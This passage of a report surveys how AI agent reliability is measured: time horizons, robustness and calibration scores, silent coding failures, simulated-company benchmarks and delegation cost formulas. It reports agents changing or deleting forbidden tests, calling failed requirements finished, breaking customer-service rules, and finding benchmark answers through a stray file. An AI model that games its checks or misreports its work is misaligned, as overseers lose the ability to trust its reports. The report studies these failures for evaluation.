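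Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's. The chart is therefore better evidence of which models are more capable, and by roughly how much, than of the exact length of task a model can handle.

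### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

A company that wants to delegate routine work may need a success rate of 99%, but METR publishes no figures for anything above 80%. At 99%, an agent fails only one task in a hundred, so METR would need many more tasks to measure its failure rate. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. And a few broken tasks could ruin the result, because even a perfect agent would score below 99% if 2% of the short tasks rejected correct work.

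METR adds that a 99% horizon would depend heavily on the choice of method. The table compares two methods for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The first column assumes a constant failure rate, and the second uses a logistic curve that also passes through the reported 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
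| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 20 seconds |

The two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 30, and neither horizon was measured. The choice of curve matters much less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two resulting rankings agreed closely, and the 50% horizons were of the same order of magnitude.

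Even the 80% horizon depends on whether it describes success on the typical task of a given length or average success over all tasks of that length. The two can differ widely because a few very hard tasks lower the average but don't affect the typical task. In an analysis by Moss, which Zhao cites, the choice between them moved the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. That may well be right, but a growth rate doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know the current value. Someone who needs 99% reliability has to measure it on the tasks in question, which is most practical for short tasks that come up often enough to supply hundreds of runs.

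## Whether an agent withstands changes, knows when it will fail and limits the damage

A time horizon describes success on tasks with one fixed wording and tools that work as documented. In ordinary use, customers phrase the same request in different ways, database fields change names, and searches time out. Even an agent that copes with all this will sometimes fail, so it also matters whether the user gets a warning and how much harm the failure does.

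Rabanser and colleagues borrow these concerns from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Engineers in those industries define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The researchers argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents, because people don't agree on what counts as a failure, and an agent may meet web pages, tools and requests that its designers did not list.

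They therefore use "reliability" in a wider sense and divide it into four parts. *Consistency* is how similar repeated runs are in their outcomes, steps and cost. *Robustness* is how well the agent maintains its success rate when conditions change. *Predictability* is how well its stated confidence matches its results. *Safety* here means only how often the agent breaks rules while doing legitimate work and how serious the consequences are. The framework does not cover deliberate attacks.

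### Robustness

An agent's robustness is the share of its normal success rate that it keeps when something changes:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions / normal success rate, capped at 1

Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness for three kinds of change: rewording the request, making tools fail, and altering the format of the tools and data. A format change might rename "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or write 14:00 as 2:00 PM. An agent that normally solves 80% of its tasks but only 68% after rewording has a prompt robustness of 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

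The cap biases the score slightly downward. Even if rewording has no effect on an agent, its result after rewording will sometimes be higher or lower by chance, but the formula counts only the decreases.

A bigger problem is that an agent that solves few tasks can still score high on robustness, because it has few successes to lose. In Princeton's results, Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024, solves 20.5% of a set of customer service tasks and has a robustness of 0.98, while GPT-5.5 solves 79.5% of the same tasks and has a robustness of 0.97. A buyer should therefore ask for the success rate under changed conditions as well as the ratio.

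### Calibration and discrimination

To measure predictability, the evaluator asks the agent after each run how confident it is that it succeeded. *Calibration* is the agreement between those numbers and the results. The evaluator sorts the runs into groups with similar stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − the average gap between confidence and success rate, weighted by the number of runs in each group

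*Discrimination* is how well the confidence numbers separate successes from failures. The evaluator pairs every successful run with every failed run and calculates the share of pairs in which the successful run had the higher confidence. Ties usually count as half, so random numbers score 0.5 on average.

The *Brier score* combines the two. With the outcome recorded as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the version used here is:

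Brier score = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and succeed on 80. The first states 80% confidence on every task. The second states 100% confidence on 60 tasks and succeeds on all of them, then states 50% on the other 40 and succeeds on half.

| | Always states 80% | States 100% or 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.88 |
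| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Failures found by checking 40 results | 8 on average | 20 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated. But the first doesn't help its user choose which results to check, so checking 40 at random finds 8 of the 20 failures on average. With the second agent, the user can find all 20 by checking the 40 doubtful results.

An agent can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. If it reports 99% confidence after every success and 98% after every failure, a user who takes the numbers literally will check almost nothing, while a user who has studied its record will know to check everything marked 98%.

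### Severity

Two file-management agents may both succeed 80% of the time, although one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by deleting them. To capture this difference, Rabanser and colleagues have a language model read each run and look for broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent. Each run with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Then:

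safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity in those runs)

An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of its runs, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.95.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well in 99% of its runs and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% has a safety score of 0.99, which would raise its overall score. Rabanser and colleagues therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a reason for concern, however good the other scores are.

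The separate score can still hide severe failures, because an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its runs also gets 0.99. Aviation regulators avoid this by setting a target just for catastrophic errors, of one per billion flight hours. For an agent with access to anything valuable, the number of high-severity violations is more informative than the safety score.

### Results for 15 models

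Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA's 165 questions and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had passed an audit. The protocol calls for five runs of every task, plus runs with five rewordings, changed data formats and faults in 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations.

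The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, corrects an earlier draft. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, explains that the old formula for outcome consistency scored a task zero unless all its runs agreed. The team also blocked three ways for the agent to find GAIA's answers, including a file in its working directory.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On the tracker, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. In late November 2026, the tracker's newest models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

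The contrast between the two ranges is partly due to the formulas. An agent that nearly always fails is consistent, and it keeps most of its tiny success rate when conditions change, so even the worst agent on the tracker scores 0.69 for reliability. The highest-ranked agent closes about 58% of the lowest-ranked agent's gap to perfect reliability, and about 70% of its gap to perfect accuracy. Reliability therefore still lags accuracy, but by less than it appears to in the raw figures.

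#### Rewording and tool faults

The tracker's 15 agents had more trouble with reworded prompts than with broken tools, averaging 0.86 for prompt robustness and 0.97 for fault robustness. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a timeout seems more serious than a casually worded request. Rewording caused larger losses on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead the agent to run a different web search, whereas in τ-bench only a few sequences of actions make sense however the customer phrases the request.

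The test of tool faults was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. An agent making 20 calls would have about a one in three chance of seeing any error.

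*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) passed the faults straight to the agent and got a different result. With faults in roughly 15% to 20% of calls, success fell by 7.5 points for a simple agent and by 10 points for one designed to reflect on its mistakes. Rewording the tasks and adding distracting details lowered success by 8.8 points, about the same amount. The study had only 20 tasks and used models from 2024 and early 2025, but its results are a reason not to assume that agents handle tool faults well.

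Some of the rewordings may also have changed the task. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One of GPT-4o's versions is about the population of Paris, which removes most of the reasoning. If other versions lost a detail that the agent needed, the resulting failures are weak evidence about its robustness.

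#### Confidence

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. A model can become less overconfident on average without its confidence becoming a better guide to which answers are wrong. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent solved 79.2% of the tasks but had the lowest discrimination, 0.57. Another agent solved only 25.7% but had a discrimination of 0.76.

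The overall predictability score is the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if the agent gets no better at predicting which runs will succeed. An agent that always states its average success rate, a, scores 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.75 for a success rate of 50% and 0.95 for 95%. In Princeton's *GPT-5.2* results for the 26 τ-bench tasks, the model succeeded in 60.3% of its runs and had a Brier score of 0.695. It would have scored 0.761 by stating 60.3% every time. In Princeton's *GPT-5.5* results, the model succeeded in 79.5% of its runs and scored 0.844, against 0.837 for always stating 79.5%. GPT-5.5's stated confidence was therefore only slightly more useful than its average success rate, although that is an improvement on GPT-5.2.

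#### Broken rules

Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its runs, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, which is possible only if at least a fifth of its runs with a violation included a high-severity one. But this average probably comes from about five runs. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, which would mean three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol, and its 6.4% violation rate would then amount to five runs. That is too few to show how often the model would do something disastrous. The judge was GPT-4o, which is much older than most of the models it assessed.

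### How faulty tasks made agents look overconfident

The 24 faulty airline tasks that the researchers left out show how bad grading can distort measurements of calibration. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger's details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy. An agent that correctly refuses to cancel and reports 95% confidence is marked wrong, which makes it look both incompetent and overconfident.

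In earlier results for 13 agents, excluding the 24 faulty tasks raises both average success and average calibration. Princeton's *Benchmark* page gives an average success rate of 44% and an average calibration of 0.54 for all 50 tasks. For the 26 sound tasks, Princeton gives 62% and 0.68. The success rates imply that the agents passed only about a quarter of the faulty tasks.

Average discrimination hardly changed, from 0.55 to 0.56, so removing the bad tasks made the agents look much less overconfident but no better at telling their successes from their failures. Individual agents could differ from this average. For *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, the model at a high effort setting, Princeton reports a discrimination of 0.62 on all 50 tasks and 0.75 on the 26 sound ones.

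When an agent is often confident in work that the grader marks wrong, an evaluator should check the grader before blaming the agent. Those runs are a good place to look for faulty tasks.

### Patches that fail every time

When a coding agent submits a patch, it implies that the work is finished. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested how reliable that signal is. Four models attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each in the same simple harness. The last column of the table is the second divided by the first.

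| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs that passed the tests | Submitted patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 18% |

Gemini submitted a patch least often, but its patches were the most likely to pass. Many of its failures were obvious. In all five runs of one task from matplotlib, a charting library, it reread the same files until it reached the 250-step limit. A simple program that looked for repeated sequences of three commands flagged every task on which Gemini never submitted anything, and it raised no false alarms for Claude or GPT-5.

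GPT-5's failures gave no such warning. It submitted a patch in all five runs on 19 of the 50 tasks, and none of the patches passed. Mehta calls this *silent semantic failure*. These tasks account for 95 of GPT-5's 139 failed runs. Llama 4 had 33 such tasks, Claude had 7 and Gemini had 4.

In one of them, the astropy library for astronomers was converting one kind of table column to another type without telling the user. The developers fixed this by removing the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning, and GPT-5 made the same choice. Comparing repeated runs would not have exposed the problem, because every run took the same approach.

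Mehta attributes this pattern to agents misreading the request the same way each time, but overly strict tests would also produce it. Aggarwal and Hu estimate that 22% of the benchmark's tasks have such tests, which would be about 11 of these 50 if the sample is typical. All four models failed 8 of the tasks in every run, and some of those tasks may be broken. The table of tasks probably overstates the number of real silent failures, but nobody has reviewed these patches to find out by how much.

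Two simple remedies barely changed the success rate. When GPT-5 had to explain how it understood the bug before editing, its rate rose from 44.4% to 46.0%, while Claude's stayed practically the same. When GPT-5 had to write a test that reproduced the bug first, its rate was 44.0%, although its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16.

Mehta also checked whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. For ten tasks, the agent received the original bug report and code that already contained the developers' fix. Each of the four models had 50 runs and submitted a change in 60% to 90% of them. GPT-5 did best, correctly submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs. Every non-empty patch counted as a change, so some may have been harmless additions such as a new test. Even so, someone who sends an agent an outdated bug report will probably get a patch back.

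### Whether stable tool choice is a good sign

Agreement between runs can still be useful evidence, depending on what agrees. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models attempt each of 19 office tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The tasks included finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences between runs came from the models.

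For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted how many insertions, deletions or substitutions it would take to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided that by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity score. If one run searches, looks up a contact and schedules a meeting, and another skips the contact lookup, the similarity is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments passed to the tools, such as search terms and message texts, were less alike, averaging 0.69 on a similar scale.

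Runs were more often correct when the agent made similar tool choices each time it repeated a task. Where the average similarity of tool choices between repeated runs was at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. Similarity in the arguments passed to the tools did not predict success, presumably because two different search terms can find the same email.

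The grading itself creates part of the link between tool choice and success. A run counted as correct only if it used all the tools the task required, so a run that skipped one differed from the others and was also marked wrong. Difficulty could also explain some of the gap, because an unclear or hard task may cause both varied tool use and errors. The models' tool sequences were less similar on deliberately vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?"

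Yagubyan found that 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two tool calls, and recommends comparing an agent's first two calls with those of a reference run and flagging any deviation for review. This takes little effort and may catch an agent that has started in an unusual direction. But the study compared stable and unstable groups of runs, and did not test whether a single unusual run is more likely to fail than other runs of the same task. The check also cannot detect the failures Mehta found, in which the usual run is wrong. The models were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and none of the tasks involved changing a codebase.

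### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are easy to anticipate. Rabanser and colleagues accept that capability alone would make a perfect agent reliable, since it would always succeed and could always state 100% confidence. But they argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that evaluators keep making benchmarks harder.

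Their own data support the objection more than they admit in their reply. The tracker's 15 agents rank in much the same order by accuracy as by overall reliability, with a rank correlation of about 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orders. Part of this correlation is built in, because the Brier score rises with accuracy. The separate measures are most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy. For example, one agent is right 50.3% of the time and has a reliability of 0.80, while another is right 52.8% of the time but has a reliability of 0.73.

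Some of these qualities, such as consistency, are not always desirable, so Rabanser and colleagues let users weight each part differently or leave it out. A review of the draft on PREreview, a site for comments on unpublished papers, criticizes the lack of a method for choosing the weights. It suggests basing the weights on whether the agent's actions can be undone and whether a person oversees the work. For an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, severity would then count for far more than a steady cost per run.

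According to the same review, an agent's own statement may be a poor measure of its confidence, because the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents how confident they were because commercial services generally don't give users access to a model's internal probabilities, and having a second model judge each run adds cost and delay. Their results are therefore relevant to what a customer can do today, but a low discrimination score may partly reflect how the researchers asked the question.

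The most important objection for coding is that Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, each with a single harness. Neither benchmark requires an agent to change a large codebase. The researchers concede that this base is narrow and plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding harnesses. The choice of benchmark clearly affects the result, since Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall reliability of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. The harness may matter just as much, as it did for Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified.

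## How benchmark results compare with results in real work

A company that delegates work to an agent needs to know how well a benchmark score predicts success in that work. This is usually called *transfer*. To make tasks that software can grade, benchmark designers leave out much of what makes a job hard. The instructions are written down, no colleagues are involved, the code comes from public projects, and a program can check the result. In a company, a colleague may know part of what is needed but not have written it down, and the code may follow conventions that no model saw in training. No program can check whether a research direction was a good choice.

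Each of these simplifications tends to raise an agent's score. But benchmarks also leave out things that help agents, such as a reviewer's comments and a second attempt, which the agents in METR's maintainer study didn't get. Comparing benchmark scores with results in real work therefore requires data on both.

### A simulated software company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents by giving them incomplete requests and colleagues who know the missing details. The benchmark has 101 development assignments, each in a different real repository. In every assignment, the agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, all played by a language model.

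*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a set-up in which the agent starts with a handoff text of about 200 words. The other requirements are spread across an average of six colleagues, and the agent can also search a project board, documents, chat histories and old change requests. Some of this evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to find out what to build, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines in 60 files, while the human fix in an average SWE-bench task changes about 33 lines.

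| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

An agent can pass 63% of the tests and complete under 8% of the assignments because an assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass. An agent that passed 63% of the tests on every assignment would complete none. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, or about eight per assignment, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. If each requirement had an independent 69% chance of being right, all eight would be right in 0.69^8, or 5%, of assignments. The model completed 7%. The two figures are close partly by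 luck, since failures tend to cluster and some requirements were missing from the reports.

Other coding benchmarks have the same kind of gap between partial and full credit. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5's partial-credit score was about 41 points higher than its full-credit rate. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents averaged 78.1% on Stripe Evals, a set of payment integrations, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. SWE-CoWork has the widest gap of the three, as one would expect from its very large assignments, although the benchmarks also use different graders.

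### Why the assignments stayed unfinished

Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start to find out how much the missing information mattered. The share of tests each model passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed more assignments.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the unchanged completion rate. GPT-6 Astra completed only eight assignments, so the experiment could easily have missed a small improvement. And if SWE-CoWork has overly strict tests like those in SWE-bench Verified, some assignments may be impossible to complete, however much information the agent has.

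The detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5's runs shows failures at every stage. The model sent an average of 93% of its first questions about a work item to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. Of the failed tests that could be matched to a requirement, 56% involved a requirement that the model knew about but had implemented wrongly or incompletely. In 49 runs, it stopped while part of the assignment was still open.

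GPT-6 Astra classified this behaviour, and nobody has done the same analysis for the other models. The 31% failure rate among "finished" requirements is more reliable because it comes from tests. Someone who relied on the handover note would wrongly believe that almost a third of those requirements were done. The agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests.

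Real colleagues might do better or worse than simulated ones. A person may notice that the agent has misunderstood something and speak up, or may take three days to answer. As Faisal points out, the study doesn't show how often the same failures would occur with real colleagues and deadlines.

### Simple tasks that involve other people

SWE-CoWork combines difficult programming with difficult coordination, so its scores don't separate the two. *CoworkerBench* keeps the technical work easy. For example, an agent might have to update a schedule, which it can do alone, and get a manager's approval before telling a customer about the change. On average, models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of those that depended on other people. They passed only 61.3% of the checks that called for discretion or fairness, such as keeping a confidence. A benchmark that leaves out colleagues can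 therefore make even simple work look much safer to delegate than it is.

People make these mistakes too. When 54 professionals did the same simulated workdays, the average agent did better than them on everything except discretion, where it did about equally well. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the agents, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. On the other hand, the professionals were new to these imaginary companies, whereas in their own jobs they would know whom to ask and what not to promise.

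A model's general ability is a weak predictor of how well it keeps confidences. Across the models tested, an index of general capability had a correlation of only 0.30 with success on checks about keeping confidences, compared with 0.87 for the other checks. A company that switches to a stronger coding model may therefore not get a more discreet one. Higher reasoning effort reduced failures to do something required by 30%, but reduced forbidden actions by only 10%.

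*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports more encouraging results for the best models. Each of its 56 tasks is a nine-hour workday in a simulated company with 15 colleagues, a handbook and nine business systems. The agent has to do routine work and advance a project that depends on other departments. A workday counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

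An agent can therefore score 10% or higher even with all-or-nothing grading and simulated colleagues. The amount of code in SWE-CoWork's assignments probably explains much of the difference in scores, though the two studies also tested different sets of models.

### Private codebases

A company's own code has rules that appear nowhere else. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks in private codebases licensed from other businesses. In one task, invoices are going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some use an outside tax service and some collect no tax, and certain customers are exempt regardless. The agent must find out how the existing code handles these cases and correct the billing.

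Claude Fable 5.1 resolved an average of 38.8% of the ten tasks over eight runs, GPT-6 Astra 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 31.2%. The 38.8% is weak evidence of the success rate to expect in a private codebase. With only ten tasks, the margin of error for other tasks of this kind is about 11 points if all ten are equally hard for the model, and about 30 if the model always solves some and never solves the rest. Fable's lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to four successful runs out of 80.

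Specific Labs also chose the codebases, built the tasks and ran the comparison itself, and outsiders can't check the graders because the code is private. It didn't run the same tasks in public code, so the results don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the code being private.

The ranking also differs from the one on ExpertCrowd-SWE, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1. Different harnesses, grading rules, tasks or chance could explain this. A buyer can't use a score on one benchmark to calculate an expected score on the other.

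### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The agent gets the same project, and evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's, which makes it possible to grade work for which nobody could write a test. The score is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

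The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. By then, a buyer who still rejected agents because of the 2025 result would have been relying on badly outdated evidence.

The share of projects that clients would accept could be higher or lower than 41.3%. A client might be satisfied with work that is slightly worse than a professional's but much cheaper, or might reject work that matches a mediocre original. The figure also can't be used to predict which projects will go well. Freelance projects usually come with a brief and a single client, so the index covers hard-to-grade work better than work inside a large organisation.

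### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

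The success rate depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to serve its users). An average of 46% would be a poor estimate for a team that does only one of these kinds of work.

The average can also rise without any improvement in the agents if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose a laboratory delegates only these two kinds of task, and agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If a third of the tasks are monitoring, the average is 43%. If monitoring grows to two thirds, the average becomes 61%. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's mix of tasks did change, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% may come from better choices about what to delegate. The change in mix could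 also have hidden some progress. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks than before.

According to that September report, OpenAI at the time used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving out those tasks makes the success rate too high. Task lengths were only estimates of how long a person would need.

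Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one intervention by a researcher, so counting only unaided successes would have cut the success rate on those tasks by more than half. Anthropic uses a looser measure, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, where "led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

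OpenAI's figures look low compared with METR's time horizons, which suggest that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR's tasks are cleaner, and its human completion times come from people new to the project. A task that takes a newcomer a day may take an OpenAI researcher two hours.

### Work that only people can judge

Developers train models on coding and mathematics partly because a program can check the answers. Benchmarks also need answers that are easy to check, so they mostly test the kind of work that is easiest to train models on. Progress on benchmarks may be weak evidence of progress on work whose quality is hard to define or takes months to become clear.

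Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this second kind in METR's November 2026 update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

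This result contrasts sharply with METR's results on coding, but it comes from a narrow set of tasks. METR's staff are experts in designing evaluations and may be demanding judges. The zero is also hard to interpret without knowing how many designs by capable people would have met their standard. The result is a good reason not to assume that an agent that can write a week's worth of software can also decide what is worth building. It doesn't measure the gap between those two abilities in other professions.

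### Time saved and tasks completed

A company may care less about whether an agent can finish tasks alone than about whether it helps employees get more done. In a 2025 trial, METR had experienced open-source developers work on real tasks and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools, which were those available in early 2025.

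METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an agent that attempted a small set of tasks from the trial on its own. Its code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. Someone has to bring such code up to standard, which can take longer than writing it.

The slowdown result is now out of date. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR concluded from a follow-up study that newer models speed developers up materially. It also concluded that this type of trial had become unreliable because some developers, expecting AI to make the work faster, refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study.

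Suppose that AI cuts half of a developer's two-hour tasks to one hour and has no effect on the rest. One task of each kind then takes three hours in total instead of four, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps all the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. Because of this kind of selection, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the raw data suggest, but the data can't show by how much.

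Many developers also work with several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Suppose three tasks take two hours each by hand, or six hours in total. With three agents working at the same time, each task might take three hours, but all three would be done after those three hours. The developer would get twice as much done per hour even though each task took 50% longer.

The share of tasks completed doesn't reveal the time saved either, because someone has to write the instructions and check the results. If the user notices every failure and then does the task from scratch, the average saving is:

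time saved per task = p × t − r

The average time an agent saves is its success rate multiplied by the time the task takes by hand, minus the time the user spends instructing the agent and checking its work. For a three-hour task and a success rate of 46%, an agent that needs half an hour of instruction and checking saves 53 minutes on average. If it needs an hour and a half, the user loses an average of 7 minutes.

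An agent's work can also save time when it is unfinished. A developer who receives most of a 3,000-line change from an agent may complete it much faster than by starting from scratch, although SWE-CoWork would count the run as a failure. But if the developer accepts a change without noticing a fault in it, someone may later spend more time finding the fault than the agent saved.

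## What evidence to gather before delegating a task

The formula for time saved assumes that the user notices every failure. In practice some failures slip through, and a single one may cost far more than the task itself. Delegating a task pays on average if the following sum is lower than the cost of having a person do it:

expected cost = agent + check + (1 − p) × [q × human cost + (1 − q) × loss]

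Here p is the agent's success rate and q is the share of its failures that the check catches. The agent's cost includes the time someone spends writing its instructions. If the check catches a failure, a person does the task from scratch. If it misses one, the loss includes finding and repairing the damage.

Suppose a company has a task that costs $400 when a person does it. The agent costs $10 and the check costs $60. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the check catches 90% of its failures, which a person then redoes. If a missed failure costs $5,000, the expected cost of delegating is 10 + 60 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 5,000), or $242, so the company should delegate. If a missed failure costs $20,000, the expected cost is $542, and a person should do the task.

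| Success rate | Failures caught | Loss from a missed failure | Expected cost | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | $5,000 | $242 | Yes |
| 80% | 90% | $20,000 | $542 | No |
| 80% | 70% | $5,000 | $426 | No |
| 95% | 90% | $20,000 | $188 | Yes |

A company therefore has to measure its check as carefully as its agent. A benchmark score helps estimate only one of the formula's six numbers, the success rate.

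*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals in many occupations, uses the same formula without the loss. On average, a professional's work on a task cost $361 and reviewing a model's version cost $86. GPT-5's version beat the professional's on 39% of tasks and cost less than a dollar to produce. Trying GPT-5 first, reviewing its work, and having a professional redo the other 61% of tasks would therefore cost about $307 per task, $54 less than using a professional for every task.

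*GDPval* acknowledges that its estimate of savings leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. When experts rated the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they called about 3% of the failures, or nearly 2% of all tasks, catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed failure would wipe out the saving. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower* repeats the calculation for GPT-5.2, which tied or beat the professionals on 72% of tasks. It gets an average saving of three hours on a seven-hour task, but also leaves out these losses.

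People make mistakes too, and counting them can change the decision. Suppose the person doing the $400 task makes an unnoticed mistake 1% of the time, and each one costs $20,000. Human work then costs $600 per task on average. Delegating costs 10 + 60 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 20,000), or $578, which is slightly less.

A company that doesn't know how much it would lose from a faulty result can work out how large the loss would have to be to change its decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of faulty results. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants did a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. GPT-4 saved 11.5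 minutes per task but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points, so using it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took a consultant less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245) to correct.

### How many trial tasks a claim needs

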